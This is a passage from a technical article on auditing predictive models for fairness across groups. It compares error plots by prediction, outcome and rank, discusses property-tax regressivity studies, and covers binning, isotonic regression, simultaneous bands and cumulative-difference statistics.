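| Mean squared error | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The predictions are right for A and overstate B's risk by half, but B has the smaller squared error. To see why, let p be the share who reoffend. Each of them has a squared error of (1 − v)², and everyone else has v², so the average is

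p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = v² + p(1 − 2v)

At v = 0.30 this is 0.09 + 0.4p, which falls as p falls. Fewer people reoffend in B, so their outcomes vary less (0.16 instead of 0.21), and the squared bias adds only 0.01. The group that reoffends less has the smaller squared error at every score below 0.5, and the group that reoffends more has it at every score above 0.5. At a score of 0.70, for example, the squared error is 0.21 for a group that reoffends at a rate of 0.70, but 0.17 for a group that reoffends at a rate of 0.80, even though the model understates the second group's risk.

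Absolute error is equally misleading. Its average is v + p(1 − 2v), so the gap between the groups is still 0.04 in the same direction. An auditor of a risk score should plot the curve of signed error instead.

### The prediction or the outcome on the horizontal axis

An auditor can plot errors against the actual outcome instead of the prediction. One plot can show a difference between groups when the other shows none. To see how large this discrepancy is, suppose that predictions and outcomes are jointly normal and the model is calibrated within each group, and that R² is the same in every group. Let μ_g be group g's mean outcome.

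Calibration means that Y = f + ε, where ε averages zero at every prediction. The predictions then also average μ_g, and ε is uncorrelated with f, so

Cov(f, Y) = Var(f) and R² = Var(f)/Var(Y)

When two variables are jointly normal, the average of one given the other is a straight line through their means. The slope of f on Y is Cov(f, Y)/Var(Y), which here equals R². Hence

E[f | Y = y, G = g] = μ_g + R²(y − μ_g) = R²y + (1 − R²)μ_g

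Subtracting B's line from A's removes the term R²y and leaves

E[f | Y = y, G = A] − E[f | Y = y, G = B] = (1 − R²)(μ_A − μ_B)

With R² = 0.4 and mean incomes of $55,000 in A and $45,000 in B, the difference is 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000 at every income:

| Actual income | Average prediction in A | Average prediction in B |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $45,000 | $39,000 |
| $50,000 | $53,000 | $47,000 |
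| $80,000 | $65,000 | $59,000 |

Yet when signed error is plotted against the prediction, both curves are flat at zero. The cause is regression to the mean. Most people who earn $80,000 earn more than their recorded characteristics suggest, so the model predicts too little for them, and the reverse holds for most people who earn $30,000. The model has no information on why, so its predictions lie closer to each group's mean than the actual incomes do, and the two groups have different means.

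Within each group, then, a plot of error against actual income slopes downward even though the model is calibrated. This downward tendency doesn't depend on normality. Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair Property Tax* that the errors of even the best possible predictor under squared error covary negatively with the outcome. The size of the covariance equals the average variance in the outcome that the model's inputs leave unexplained.

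### Sufficiency and separation

Each horizontal axis has a matching fairness criterion. Sufficiency requires that the outcome not depend on group among people with the same prediction, which makes the groups' curves against the prediction coincide. For yes-or-no outcomes, sufficiency is what Liu and colleagues call group calibration. Separation, which Xi and Yu favor, requires that the prediction not depend on group among people with the same outcome, which makes the curves against the outcome coincide. For quantities such as income, coinciding curves don't guarantee either criterion, because two groups can have the same average at every level but different scatter around it.

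The formula above shows that a calibrated model has no gap on either axis only when the groups have equal means or R² is 1. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. If a score is calibrated within groups, its average among people with a yes outcome and its average among people with a no outcome can't both be equal across groups unless predictions are perfect or the groups have the same overall rate of yes outcomes.

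The plots of error against the prediction and against the outcome normally conflict, so the auditor has to decide which question matters. A lender who sets a credit limit knows the predicted income but not the actual one, and needs the plot against the prediction, which shows how far off predictions of that size tend to be in each group. A member of B who earns $50,000 may complain that people in A with the same income get predictions $6,000 higher on average, which only the plot against the outcome shows.

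The complaint is partly justified. A developer could predict $55,000 for every member of A and $45,000 for every member of B, ignoring everything about a person except group membership. Each group's average error would be zero at the only prediction its members receive. Plotting error against the outcome instead would show a gap of the full $10,000 between the groups. That gap shrinks as better information raises R².

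Without better information, closing the gap between people with equal incomes creates errors among people with equal predictions. The developers could lower A's predictions by $3,000 and raise B's by $3,000. People with equal incomes would then receive equal predictions on average, but at every level of prediction the model would understate A's incomes by an average of $3,000 and overstate B's by the same amount. To remove the downward slope as well, the developers could stretch each group's original predictions away from its mean by a factor of 1/R² = 2.5. At every income, the average prediction would then equal the actual income in both groups. But the mean squared error would rise from 0.6 to 1.5 times the variance of incomes within the group, which is worse than predicting the group's mean for everyone.

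For finding faults in a model, plotting error against the prediction is the better default. If a model predicts the average outcome and makes the best use of its inputs, including group membership if it matters, its average signed error is zero at every prediction for each group. When error is plotted against the actual outcome, even this model's curve slopes, and groups with different average outcomes usually have different curves. An auditor who sees a gap between groups on that plot can't attribute it to a fault in the model without knowing how accurate the predictions could have been.

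### The dispute over property assessments

Property tax researchers have argued about the same problem for years, though most of their work compares cheap homes with expensive ones rather than comparing protected groups. US local governments tax homes in proportion to an assessor's estimate of their market value. If assessors overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, the tax is regressive, meaning owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value. The usual test takes homes that sold, divides each valuation by the sale price, and checks whether this ratio falls as the price rises. This puts the outcome, sale price, on the horizontal axis.

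The problem is large by this kind of test. Berry (2021), in *Reassessing the Property Tax*, reports that homes in the bottom tenth of sale prices have, on average, twice the assessment ratio of homes in the top tenth of the same jurisdiction. Smith and colleagues use 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 and find regressive assessments in 98% of counties, based on the slope of the log ratio against the log price.

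A sale price includes luck. Suppose every home in a town is worth exactly $200,000 and the assessor values each one at $200,000. Some sellers are in a hurry and some buyers bargain badly, so half the homes sell for $180,000 and half for $220,000. The ratio of assessed value to sale price is then 1.11 for the cheaper sales and 0.91 for the more expensive ones, which makes the assessments look regressive even though they are perfect.

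McMillen and Singh (2022), in *Measures of Vertical Inequality in Assessments*, call the regression-based tests seriously flawed because they tend to show regressivity even where there is none. McMillen and Singh propose comparing the whole distribution of valuations with the whole distribution of prices, for example by using Gini coefficients, which measure inequality. Luck still affects this comparison because it makes prices more unequal. In the town above, the Gini coefficient is 0 for valuations and 0.05 for sale prices, which would still count as slightly regressive.

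Berry maintains that measurement error in sale prices can't explain the national pattern. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose valuations are perfect and log prices within a jurisdiction follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6. Random error in sale prices would need a standard deviation of about 0.34 on the log scale to make the ratio of valuation to price twice as high in the bottom tenth of sales by price as in the top tenth. About a third of homes would then have to sell for at least 41% more or 29% less than they were worth, which is hard to believe of ordinary sales between strangers.

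Besides luck, a second source of regression to the mean is what the assessor doesn't know. Smith and colleagues consider this the main cause of regressivity today. Buyers tour a home and have it inspected, while assessors usually can't see the inside. A house with a ruined kitchen therefore gets the valuation of a typical house on its street, and its owner pays too much tax. The valuation may still be right on average for all the homes that receive it. In this case the downward slope on the outcome axis reflects a real burden, even if the assessor has made the best use of the available data.

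The relative size of the two sources matters more than the direction of the slope, since almost any assessor with incomplete information will have a negative slope. The figure of 98% of counties is therefore not very informative by itself. Acevedo Villena and colleagues, two of whom work for the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, report a root mean squared error of 0.289 in log price for a machine-learning model of the kind the office uses. If the model is close to the best possible, the covariance of its errors with log price is about −0.289², or −0.084. Luck with a standard deviation of 0.1 would account for 0.01 of that, roughly an eighth, and missing information would account for the rest.

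#### Sorting by price, valuation or both

Sorting homes by valuation instead of price creates the opposite bias. Homes that the assessor overvalues by mistake move up into the higher groups, so the ratio tends to rise with the valuation and the assessments look progressive. The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), which publishes voluntary standards for the profession, describes both biases in its draft *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026). The IAAO's solution is to sort homes by the average of the sale price and the valuation, after rescaling valuations by their median ratio. The analyst splits the homes into two, four or ten groups, depending on the number of sales, and compares the median ratios of the top and bottom groups. Under the draft, a difference of up to 10% of the overall median is acceptable.

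IAAO says that averaging reduces the bias, and it does no more than that. Let a be the log valuation and q the log price. The covariance between the log ratio, a − q, and the average, (a + q)/2, is

½[Var(a) − Var(q)]

If the auditor sorts homes by the average of valuation and price, the covariance between that average and the error (valuation minus price) is zero only if valuations are as spread out as prices. Calibrated valuations are less spread out, and for them the covariance is half what it would be if the auditor sorted by price alone. In the town of identical homes, each is valued at $200,000 and sells for either $180,000 or $220,000. The averages are therefore $190,000 and $210,000, and the ratio of valuation to price still falls from 1.11 at the lower average to 0.91 at the higher one.

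The formula also implies that more widely spread valuations do better on such a test, whether or not the extra spread is accurate. That may be part of the reason for a surprising result from Cook County. Acevedo Villena and colleagues compared a linear regression with the machine-learning model on 38,290 sales. The machine-learning model had the higher R², 0.89 against 0.80, but the top group's median ratio was 26.5% below the bottom group's, compared with 11.6% for the linear regression. (These differences are again percentages of the overall median.)

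They also tried stretching a version of the machine-learning model's log valuations away from their center. A 16% stretch was enough to flatten the slope against price in validation data, but on the later test sales it reduced R² from 0.89 to 0.81 and raised the mean absolute error from about $76,000 to $87,000.

The ratios for all ten groups are more informative than a slope. For the machine-learning model, the median ratio was 1.15 in the lowest group and between 0.91 and 0.96 in the other nine. Regression to the mean with normally distributed log prices would make the ratio fall steadily across the groups. A high ratio in only the lowest group suggests something specific to the cheapest homes, or to their recorded sale prices, which an assessor could investigate.

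Errors in property records can also bias estimates of regressivity. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) compares commercial property data with ground-truth records. It finds that data from the company Cotality, which Smith and colleagues used, tend to understate regressivity, while data from its competitor ATTOM generally overstate it.

Because the law sets the tax in proportion to value, the question here is about people with the same outcome, and plotting error against the prediction can't answer it. The best horizontal axis would be a measure of value independent of both the sale price and the assessor's model, an option the IAAO also allows. Income has a similar problem if the outcome is one year's earnings, because a good or bad year affects earnings much as luck affects a sale price.

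### Plotting errors by rank

RISE, which Chen and Grant released in February 2026, sorts the errors and plots them by rank, so its horizontal axis shows neither the prediction nor the outcome. It rescales the ranks to run from 0 to 1 so that groups of different sizes can be compared. The curve is typically S-shaped, with large underpredictions at the left, small errors in the middle and large overpredictions at the right. An algorithm marks the two "knees" where the curve bends between small and large errors.

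Chen and Grant calculate three indicators from these curves:

- F_mean is 1 − |d_A − d_B|/2, where d_A and d_B are the groups' median errors (despite the name). A value of 1 means equal medians.
- F_shift is the difference between the groups in the rank at which a knee occurs, divided by that knee's rank for everyone together and averaged over the two knees. Lower is better.
- F_acc is the same calculation for the size of the error at the knees. Lower is again better.

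They demonstrate the tool on BDD100K, a large set of driving data, where they simulate changes in conditions such as clear and rainy weather. They compare three training methods:

| Method | Accuracy | F_mean | F_shift | F_acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 98.3% | 0.942 | 0.395 | 1.449 |
| IRM | 48.9% | 0.960 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| MBDG | 96.0% | 0.933 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

IRM has the best value on all three fairness indicators, and its errors are about equally large in both groups, but it gets more than half of its predictions wrong. In Chen and Grant's figures, IGA is the most accurate method and has by far the worst F_shift and F_acc. These figures don't support their description of IGA as a good balance of accuracy and fairness, or of MBDG as the most accurate method but one with significant disparities. IGA's F_acc of 1.449 may exaggerate the disparity, because the calculation divides by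 the overall error at the knee, which can be close to zero for an accurate model. Chen and Grant don't identify the two groups, so readers can't tell from the results which would be worse off.

F_mean works poorly for yes-or-no outcomes in particular. In the earlier example, both groups have a predicted risk of 0.30, but 30% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffend. Most people in both groups don't reoffend, so the median error is +0.30 in each and F_mean is a perfect 1, even though the predictions overestimate the second group's risk by ten percentage points.

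A plot of sorted errors shows each group's distribution of errors, with rank on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis. The height at rank 0.25 is the error that a quarter of the group falls below. A person's horizontal position depends on how their error ranks within the group, not on their prediction, so two people with a prediction of 0.30 are far apart on the curve if only one of them reoffends.

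RISE is useful for checking whether one group has more large errors than another, but not for finding where in the range of predictions those errors occur.

### Predicted values or percentiles

The horizontal axis can show predictions in their own units, such as dollars, or in percentiles. Dollars are easier to act on. If a lender requires a predicted income of $40,000, the auditor needs to know the error at $40,000, a threshold that means the same thing even when next year's applicants are richer. But because incomes have a long upper tail, an axis that runs to $500,000 squeezes most people into the left-hand tenth, and a few high earners determine the shape of the rest of the plot. A logarithmic scale reduces this crowding.

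On a percentile scale, equal lengths of the axis hold equal numbers of people, so each person gets equal visual weight. The tenths that IAAO recommends for large samples work this way. But the same dollar prediction can fall at different percentiles in different populations, which makes it harder to compare two years or two cities.

Auditors who use percentiles should calculate them from all groups together. Percentiles calculated within each group bring back differences in composition, because the same percentile can correspond to different predictions in different groups. Suppose the model is right for everyone with a prediction below $50,000 and $2,000 too high for everyone above it, regardless of group. If the median prediction is $55,000 in group A and $45,000 in group B, a plot by within-group percentile shows an error of +$2,000 for A and zero for B at the 50th percentile, even though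 people with the same prediction have the same average error in both groups.

A reasonable compromise is to space the axis by overall percentile and label it in dollars.

### Choosing the groups

The obvious groups to compare are those listed in law, such as groups based on race, sex and age. An auditor may also want to include any group that the user of the predictions has a motive and the means to treat differently. One example is patients with mental health disorders whom insurers find unprofitable.

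Group membership should not depend too closely on the outcome. In a study of medical spending, people who spend time in hospital during the year will have higher costs than a model could have predicted in January, so their average error will be negative even if the model is as good as its inputs allow. Plotting error against the actual outcome causes the same problem.

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know who belongs to a group. Smith and colleagues had no data on individual homeowners' race, so they compared small census areas by their share of Black residents. Adding census data to valuation models lowered valuations on average in areas where more than about 30% of residents were Black. They caution that this average could reflect changes in the valuations of other residents' homes in those areas.

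Comparing group B with the whole population understates how much B differs from other people, because the population includes B. If B makes up a share π(v) of the people with prediction v, the difference in average error between B and the whole population is 1 − π(v) times the difference between B and everyone else. Suppose B's average error is $5,000 higher than other people's at every level of predicted income, and B makes up 60% of those with low predictions and 10% of those with high ones. Compared with the whole population, B's error is $2,000 higher at the low level and $4,500 higher at the high level. The disparity appears to grow with predicted income, although it is constant. Comparing B with everyone outside it avoids this.

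#### Intersections

People belong to several groups at once, and errors can cancel between them even at a single level of prediction. These are mean signed errors for people with a predicted income of $50,000, with equal numbers in each of the four combinations:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +$4,000 | −$4,000 | $0 |
| White | −$4,000 | +$4,000 | $0 |
| Both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

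Curves by race alone or by sex alone would be at zero here. Only the curves for the four combinations show that the model overestimates the incomes of Black women and white men and underestimates those of Black men and white women.

Combining two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands gives 40 groups, each with its own curve. With ten levels of prediction per curve, that makes 400 averages, many based on very few people. An auditor can start with the curves for single characteristics, then add combinations where there is some reason to suspect a disparity, such as past discrimination, complaints or the model's inputs. It is best to choose these combinations before looking at the errors, because some of the 400 averages will be far from zero by chance.

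## Estimating the curves and their uncertainty

The signed error curve b_g(v) averages the errors of everyone in group g with prediction v. A real data set may contain only one person with a predicted income of exactly $43,817, so an auditor has to average over people with similar predictions and allow for chance. The steps are:

1. Take data that the developers did not use to train, tune or recalibrate the model.
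2. Calculate each person's error, f − Y, and squared error.
3. Sort people by prediction.
4. Within each group, average the errors of people with neighboring predictions, using the same bins or smoothing settings for every group.
5. Add uncertainty bands to each group's curve and to the difference between the curves.
6. Draw a histogram of each group's predictions under the plot, to show how many people lie behind each stretch of a curve.
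7. Shade the ranges where either group has few or no members, and don't report a gap there.

The first step matters because a model can look fair on its training data by construction. A least squares regression with an intercept always has a mean training error of zero. If its inputs include an indicator for each group, the mean training error is also zero within every group, but these means don't have to be zero for new people.

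### Bins and local smoothing

The simplest way to average is to divide the range of predictions into bins and plot each group's average error in each bin. Economists call this a binned scatter plot. Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019), in *On Binscatter*, point out that it is an estimate of a curve that stays constant within each bin and jumps at the edges. They object to the habit of always using 10 or 20 bins. Instead, they derive the number for each data set that best balances the blur from wide bins against the noise from narrow ones. For plain bin averages, that number grows with the cube root of the sample size, so it only doubles when there are eight times as many people.

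They also simulate four data sets that have different amounts of scatter but produce identical binned plots. This is another reason to draw the squared error curve next to the signed one.

Bins can have equal widths or contain equal numbers of people. Ten equal-width bins covering predictions from $10,000 to $210,000 are each $20,000 wide and easy to read, but the top few may contain only a dozen people in total. Equal-count bins make the averages about equally reliable, but the top bin might run from $110,000 to $210,000.

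A bin that wide can make two groups' average errors differ even when their error curves are the same. Suppose the curve for both A and B rises steadily from +$2,000 at a prediction of $100,000 to +$12,000 at $200,000. If a bin covers this range, and the average prediction in it is $120,000 for A and $160,000 for B, their average errors are $4,000 and $8,000. The $4,000 difference is entirely due to how each group's predictions are distributed within the bin. Narrower bins reduce this problem, as does choosing the boundaries from all groups together, as with percentiles.

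Local smoothing replaces the bins with a moving window. At each prediction v, the auditor averages the errors of people near v, giving the closest people the most weight. A common version, LOESS, fits a short line or curve inside the window instead of a flat average, which helps where the errors are rising or falling. The width of the window involves the same compromise as the width of a bin. Smoothing makes a curve look better supported than it is because neighboring points are estimated from mostly the same people, and one person with an enormous income may produce a bump that spans half the plot.

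### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. It assumes only that, within a group, people with higher predictions have average outcomes that are at least as high. Gneiting and Resin use it to draw reliability diagrams, which plot average outcomes against predictions, for quantities such as income. The algorithm sorts people by prediction and starts with each person in a separate block. Whenever a block has a higher average outcome than the next one, it merges the two, and it continues until the averages never fall. Here are five people, with amounts in thousands of dollars:

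| Prediction | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 28 | 44 | 36 | 50 | 46 |
| Fitted average | 28 | 40 | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| Prediction minus fitted average | +2 | 0 | +10 | +12 | +22 |

The algorithm merges the second person with the third and the fourth with the fifth. The reliability diagram connects the fitted averages with straight lines, and the last row of the table gives the estimated signed error curve.

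There is no bin width to choose, so two auditors with the same data will draw the same curve. The main risk is the assumption that a group's average outcome never falls as the prediction rises. If it does fall over some range, the fitted averages are flat there, and the signed error rises by a dollar for every dollar of prediction. An auditor who sees a long stretch with that slope should also look at the bin averages. The ends of the curve are unreliable too. In the table, the lowest fitted average depends on one person.

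Gneiting and Resin use the same fit to split the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, and discrimination is the variance of the fitted averages. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the predictions and the fitted averages. Calculated for one group, it estimates the average of b_g(v)². It is the sum of the square of the group's mean error and a remainder, which is the part the mean error doesn't measure. In the earlier example of a group whose errors were +$5,000 at low predictions and −$5,000 at high ones, the squared mean error is zero and the remainder is the full 25 million.

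### Noise and false alarms

Suppose individual errors in predicted income have a standard deviation of $40,000. The standard error of a bin's average is this figure divided by the square root of the number of people in the bin:

- 100 people: $40,000/10 = $4,000
- 25 people: $40,000/5 = $8,000

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it is ±$7,840 for the larger bin and ±$15,680 for the smaller one. An average error of $10,000 would be clear evidence of overprediction in the larger bin but compatible with chance in the smaller one.

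To test a gap between two groups, the auditor needs the standard error of the difference. With 100 people from each group, it is √(4,000² + 4,000²), or about $5,660, so a gap of more than about $11,100 is significant at the 5% level. The two groups' separate intervals would still overlap until the gap reached $15,680, so the common shortcut of checking for overlap misses significant gaps between those two amounts.

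Noise also distorts any summary that drops the sign of the curve. The popular integrated calibration index, for example, averages the absolute height of a smoothed signed error curve. Noise pushes this index up, and *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) addresses this problem. If a model is perfectly calibrated but each bin average has a standard error of $4,000, the average absolute height is about $3,200. With a standard error of $8,000, it is about $6,400. A minority group with a quarter as many people in each bin would therefore seem twice as miscalibrated, even though the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

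#### Simultaneous bands

An interval that is right 95% of the time at one prediction is not right 95% of the time everywhere. If an auditor tests ten independent bins at the 5% level and the model is calibrated, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Of the 400 averages from 40 intersectional groups, about 20 would be significant by chance if each were tested with its own 95% interval. Such intervals are called pointwise. A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the whole true curve with 95% probability.

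For ten bins, the easiest way to build a simultaneous band is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each bin then gets a 99.5% interval of about ±2.81 standard errors. With 100 people per bin, the interval widens from ±$7,840 to about ±$11,230, a fairly small increase given that the chance of a false alarm falls from 40% to 5%.

The points on a smoothed curve aren't independent, so a Bonferroni correction for hundreds of them would be far too strict. The software described in *Binscatter Regressions* (2019) uses simulation to find how many standard errors the band should extend on each side of the curve. It repeatedly generates random noise with the same correlations as the estimated curve and records the largest deviation each time, in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations replaces 1.96. The software also corrects for the blurring that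 wide bins cause, because a band that allows only for sampling noise can be too narrow around a blurred curve.

#### Gneiting and Resin's consistency bands

Gneiting and Resin draw a different kind of band. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve. A consistency band surrounds the line where average outcomes equal predictions, and shows how far the estimate might stray from that line if the model were calibrated. For predictions of a mean, the method works as follows:

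1. Calculate each person's residual, Y − f (the error with its sign reversed), and subtract the mean residual from all of them so that they average zero.
2. Give each person an artificial outcome, equal to the prediction plus a residual drawn at random from the whole data set.
3. Fit an isotonic regression to the artificial outcomes.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. At each prediction, the middle 90% of the fitted values form the band.

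These bands are pointwise, so an estimated curve will often leave them somewhere by chance. They also depend on residuals being independent of predictions, which is doubtful for income. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of $10,000 in the lower half of predictions and $50,000 in the upper half. Drawing from the pooled residuals gives everyone a standard deviation of about $36,000, so the band is more than three times as wide as it should be for low predictions and too narrow for high ones. When errors are averaged over 100 people in the upper half, a band meant to exclude 10% of results from a calibrated model would exclude about 24%.

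Gneiting and Resin call the procedure crude and ask for better ones. An auditor can improve it by working on one group at a time, shifting the residuals of people with similar predictions so that they average zero, and then drawing only from those residuals. The band still tests whether the model is calibrated for one group, so testing for a gap between two groups requires a separate calculation.

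#### Bands for risk scores

Yes-or-no outcomes allow a stronger guarantee. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) constructs simultaneous bands that are valid at any sample size, again assuming that the true rate never falls as the score rises. Suppose the data for people with scores between 0.2 and 0.3 allow a true rate of at most 35%. The rate at a score of 0.2 or lower then can't exceed 35% either. The method calculates such upper limits, and matching lower limits, for every range of scores. It corrects for the number of ranges and keeps the tightest limits at each score.

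The resulting bands are wide. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that bands narrow enough to be useful need at least 5,000 observations, which many protected groups in an audit won't have. They also warn that resampling is unreliable in theory for isotonic regression, so an auditor can't trust a confidence band made just by drawing new samples of people from the data and refitting the curve.

A simultaneous band can support a favorable conclusion. If the whole band for a group lies within three percentage points of perfect calibration, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model is never off by more than that for the group. An ordinary test can only fail to find a problem, or find one too small to matter. Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example from a large data set on low birth weight. The standard Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and actual rates in bins, rejected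 a model even though the band included perfect calibration at every score and was narrow at the low scores that mattered most.

### Small groups and missing overlap

When one group is much smaller than the other, it contributes nearly all of the noise in the estimated gap. If a bin has 2,500 members of A and 25 members of B, and both groups have a standard deviation of $40,000, the standard error of the difference is about $8,040. It would still be $8,000 if the auditor knew A's average exactly, so more data on A would barely reduce it.

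An auditor can calculate in advance how many people the audit needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $10,000 gap in a single bin at the 5% level, the auditor needs about 250 people from each group in that bin. With ten bins and a Bonferroni correction, the auditor needs about 430 from each group per bin, or 4,300 members of each group spread evenly over the range, so a flat gap curve based on 300 members of B is weak evidence of equal treatment.

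These calculations assume that averages are roughly normally distributed, which is optimistic for small bins of high earners. In a bin of 25 people, one person who earns $2 million more than predicted lowers the average error by $80,000. The auditor can check whether a gap remains without its few largest errors, but leaving them out permanently would change what the gap measures, since those incomes are real.

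Smoothing software may draw a curve even where a group has no members, by extending the trend from lower predictions. To mark where the curves are too imprecise, the auditor can choose a maximum standard error and shade any part of the range where either group has too few members to meet it. A standard error of $5,000 or less, for example, requires at least 64 people from each group in the bin or smoothing window. Merging bins until they are large enough can bring back the false gaps that arise when the groups are distributed differently within a wide bin.

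### Cumulative differences

Mark Tygert, a researcher at Meta, argues that auditors should stop using bins. Tygert (2021), in *A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations*, compares two groups by adding up their differences from the lowest prediction to the highest. He sorts everyone by prediction and cuts the list wherever the group changes, which produces alternating blocks of A and B. He then compares each block with its two neighbors, which belong to the other group, and keeps a running total. Tygert works with outcomes. Using errors instead gives the gap between the signed error curves directly, as in this example with six blocks (in thousands of dollars):

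| Block | Group | Mean error | Gap, B minus A | Running total divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +2 | | |
| 2 | B | +5 | 5 − (2 + 0)/2 = 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | A | 0 | (5 + 7)/2 − 0 = 6 | 2.50 |
| 4 | B | +7 | 7 − (0 + 2)/2 = 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | A | +2 | (7 + 3)/2 − 2 = 3 | 4.75 |
| 6 | B | +3 | | |

The plot starts at zero and takes four steps, one for each gap, each covering a quarter of the horizontal axis. The slope over any stretch is the average gap there. For example, the plot rises by 4 over the first three steps, which cover three quarters of the axis, so the slope is 5.33, the average of 4, 6 and 6. Where the line is horizontal, there is no gap, however high the line is. The final height, 4.75, is the average gap over the whole range.

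Two numbers summarize the plot. Let C_j be its height after j of the n steps, with C_0 = 0. Then

Kolmogorov-Smirnov = max |C_j|

Kuiper = max C_j − min C_j

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the line's greatest distance from zero, and the Kuiper statistic is the distance from its lowest point to its highest. The Kuiper statistic also equals the largest total gap, in absolute value, over any continuous range of predictions, divided by n. Kloumann, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Cumulative differences between paired samples*, note that it can therefore detect differences that cancel out in the overall average. If B's error is $5,000 above A's in the lower half of the range and $5,000 below it in the upper half, the line climbs to $2,500 and returns to zero, so the average gap is zero but both statistics are $2,500.

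#### Tygert's simulated example

In Tygert's first test, one group has 10,000 people with scores concentrated around 0.5, and the other has 7,000 with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Outcomes are yes or no. The true rates vary smoothly with the score in each group, except that the groups swap rates in a short range near 0.9. Sorting and cutting the list gives n = 6,451 differences.

The usual plot smooths over the jumps near 0.9 when it uses ten bins, and with fifty it shows some sign of them but is too noisy to read at lower scores. The cumulative plot bends clearly at the jumps and is still readable elsewhere. The Kuiper statistic is 0.0974 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.0972, each about 7.8 times σ = 1/√n, Tygert's cautious estimate of the noise. When he repeats the test with the same scores but no gap, the statistics fall to 1.1 and 0.8 times σ, respectively.

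The analysis of real data uses the American Community Survey to compare households with the same income in different California counties. At the lowest incomes, the share of households with limited English differs sharply between Alameda and Placer counties. Only plots with 100 bins show this spike in the difference, and they are very noisy at other incomes.

#### Are bins really unnecessary?

These examples show persuasively that no fixed bin width suits both a narrow jump and a small gap that extends over half the range. But Tygert's comparisons use round numbers of bins, such as 10, 50 and 100. A fairer comparison would also include simultaneous bands and the data-driven choice of the number of bins that Cattaneo and colleagues recommend.

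The cumulative plot also requires a compromise between detail and noise. A reader who wants to know the gap near $60,000 has to decide how long a stretch of the line to measure. A short stretch contains few people, so its slope is as noisy as the average of a narrow bin. The advantage is that the reader can choose the length instead of the auditor fixing it in advance.

On a cumulative plot, readers have to judge the gap from the slope of the line, but most are used to reading a value from its height. Someone who sees the line peak above $80,000 could easily conclude that the gap is largest there, when it has just fallen to zero. A judge or a regulator would probably understand a binned plot with bands more quickly. The cumulative plot also shows only the difference between groups, so the line is flat if the model overpredicts by $10,000 for everyone.

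The method also needs every prediction to be different, so ties have to be broken by adding tiny random amounts, which change the plot slightly each time. In the basic version, each block counts once regardless of its size, so a long range with members of only one group shrinks to a single step. Missing overlap between the groups then hardly affects the plot, so the histogram is still needed to reveal it.

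Tygert prefers to compare a group with the full population where possible. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2021) develops this comparison, which doesn't need distinct predictions and has less bias from comparing people whose predictions differ slightly. But like any comparison with the full population, the plot understates the gap between the group and everyone else.

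For incomes, the noise estimate needs particular care, since σ = 1/√n holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. Tygert (2024), in *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index*, extends the method to any numerical outcome and uses it to show that men have a higher body mass index than women of the same height. He estimates the noise from the changes between successive gaps, D_j, because a gap that varies slowly mostly cancels out of those changes. With equal weights, his formula is approximately

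σ² = Σ (D_j − D_{j−1})² / n²

The formula seems to give too small a value. Suppose 1,000 people alternate between A and B, their errors have a standard deviation of $40,000, and there is no gap. The final height of the plot is almost exactly the difference between two averages of 500 people each, which has a standard error of about $2,530, but the formula gives about $1,270. Successive gaps share blocks, so they tend to move together and change less from one to the next than the formula assumes. Auditors who use the formula should first test it on simulated data with no gap.

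#### Local gaps that the summaries miss

The two statistics can miss a large gap in a narrow range, because both measure a total and such a gap adds little to it. Kloumann and colleagues write that cumulative graphs always reveal all significant features, which may be nearly true of the graphs but isn't true of these statistics. Suppose 10,000 people alternate between the groups, errors again have a standard deviation of $40,000, and B's error is $20,000 higher than A's in 2% of the range. This adds 0.02 × $20,000 = $400 to the plot's height, half of its standard error of $800, so the Kuiper statistic would probably miss the gap. An auditor who had a reason to examine those 200 people separately would find a gap of about 3.5 standard errors.

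Gaps that keep changing direction also cancel out. If the gap alternates between +$5,000 and −$5,000 in successive tenths of the range, the plot zigzags between zero and $500, and both statistics are $500 even though the groups are $5,000 apart everywhere.

Kloumann and colleagues found such a case in data on 63,826 donors to a veterans' organization. They compared each person's donations in 1995 and 1996, with the donors ordered along a path through all combinations of age and neighborhood income. The path can give priority to either variable. One order produced a rapidly oscillating graph and a Kuiper statistic of 2.5 standard errors. The other produced similarly steep slopes but fewer oscillations, and a statistic of 4.2. Predictions have only one natural order, so an auditor can't fix the problem by reordering them and has to look at the graph.

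Neither statistic detects a difference in scatter when the auditor applies it to signed errors, but either can when applied to squared errors. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya, 2024) presents a more general test, which compares the entire distributions of two outcomes at the same value of another variable. The test requires paired observations, so the auditor would first have to match members of A and B with nearly equal predictions. It also produces a single result for the whole range, so the auditor can't tell from it where the groups differ.

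### Testing many groups

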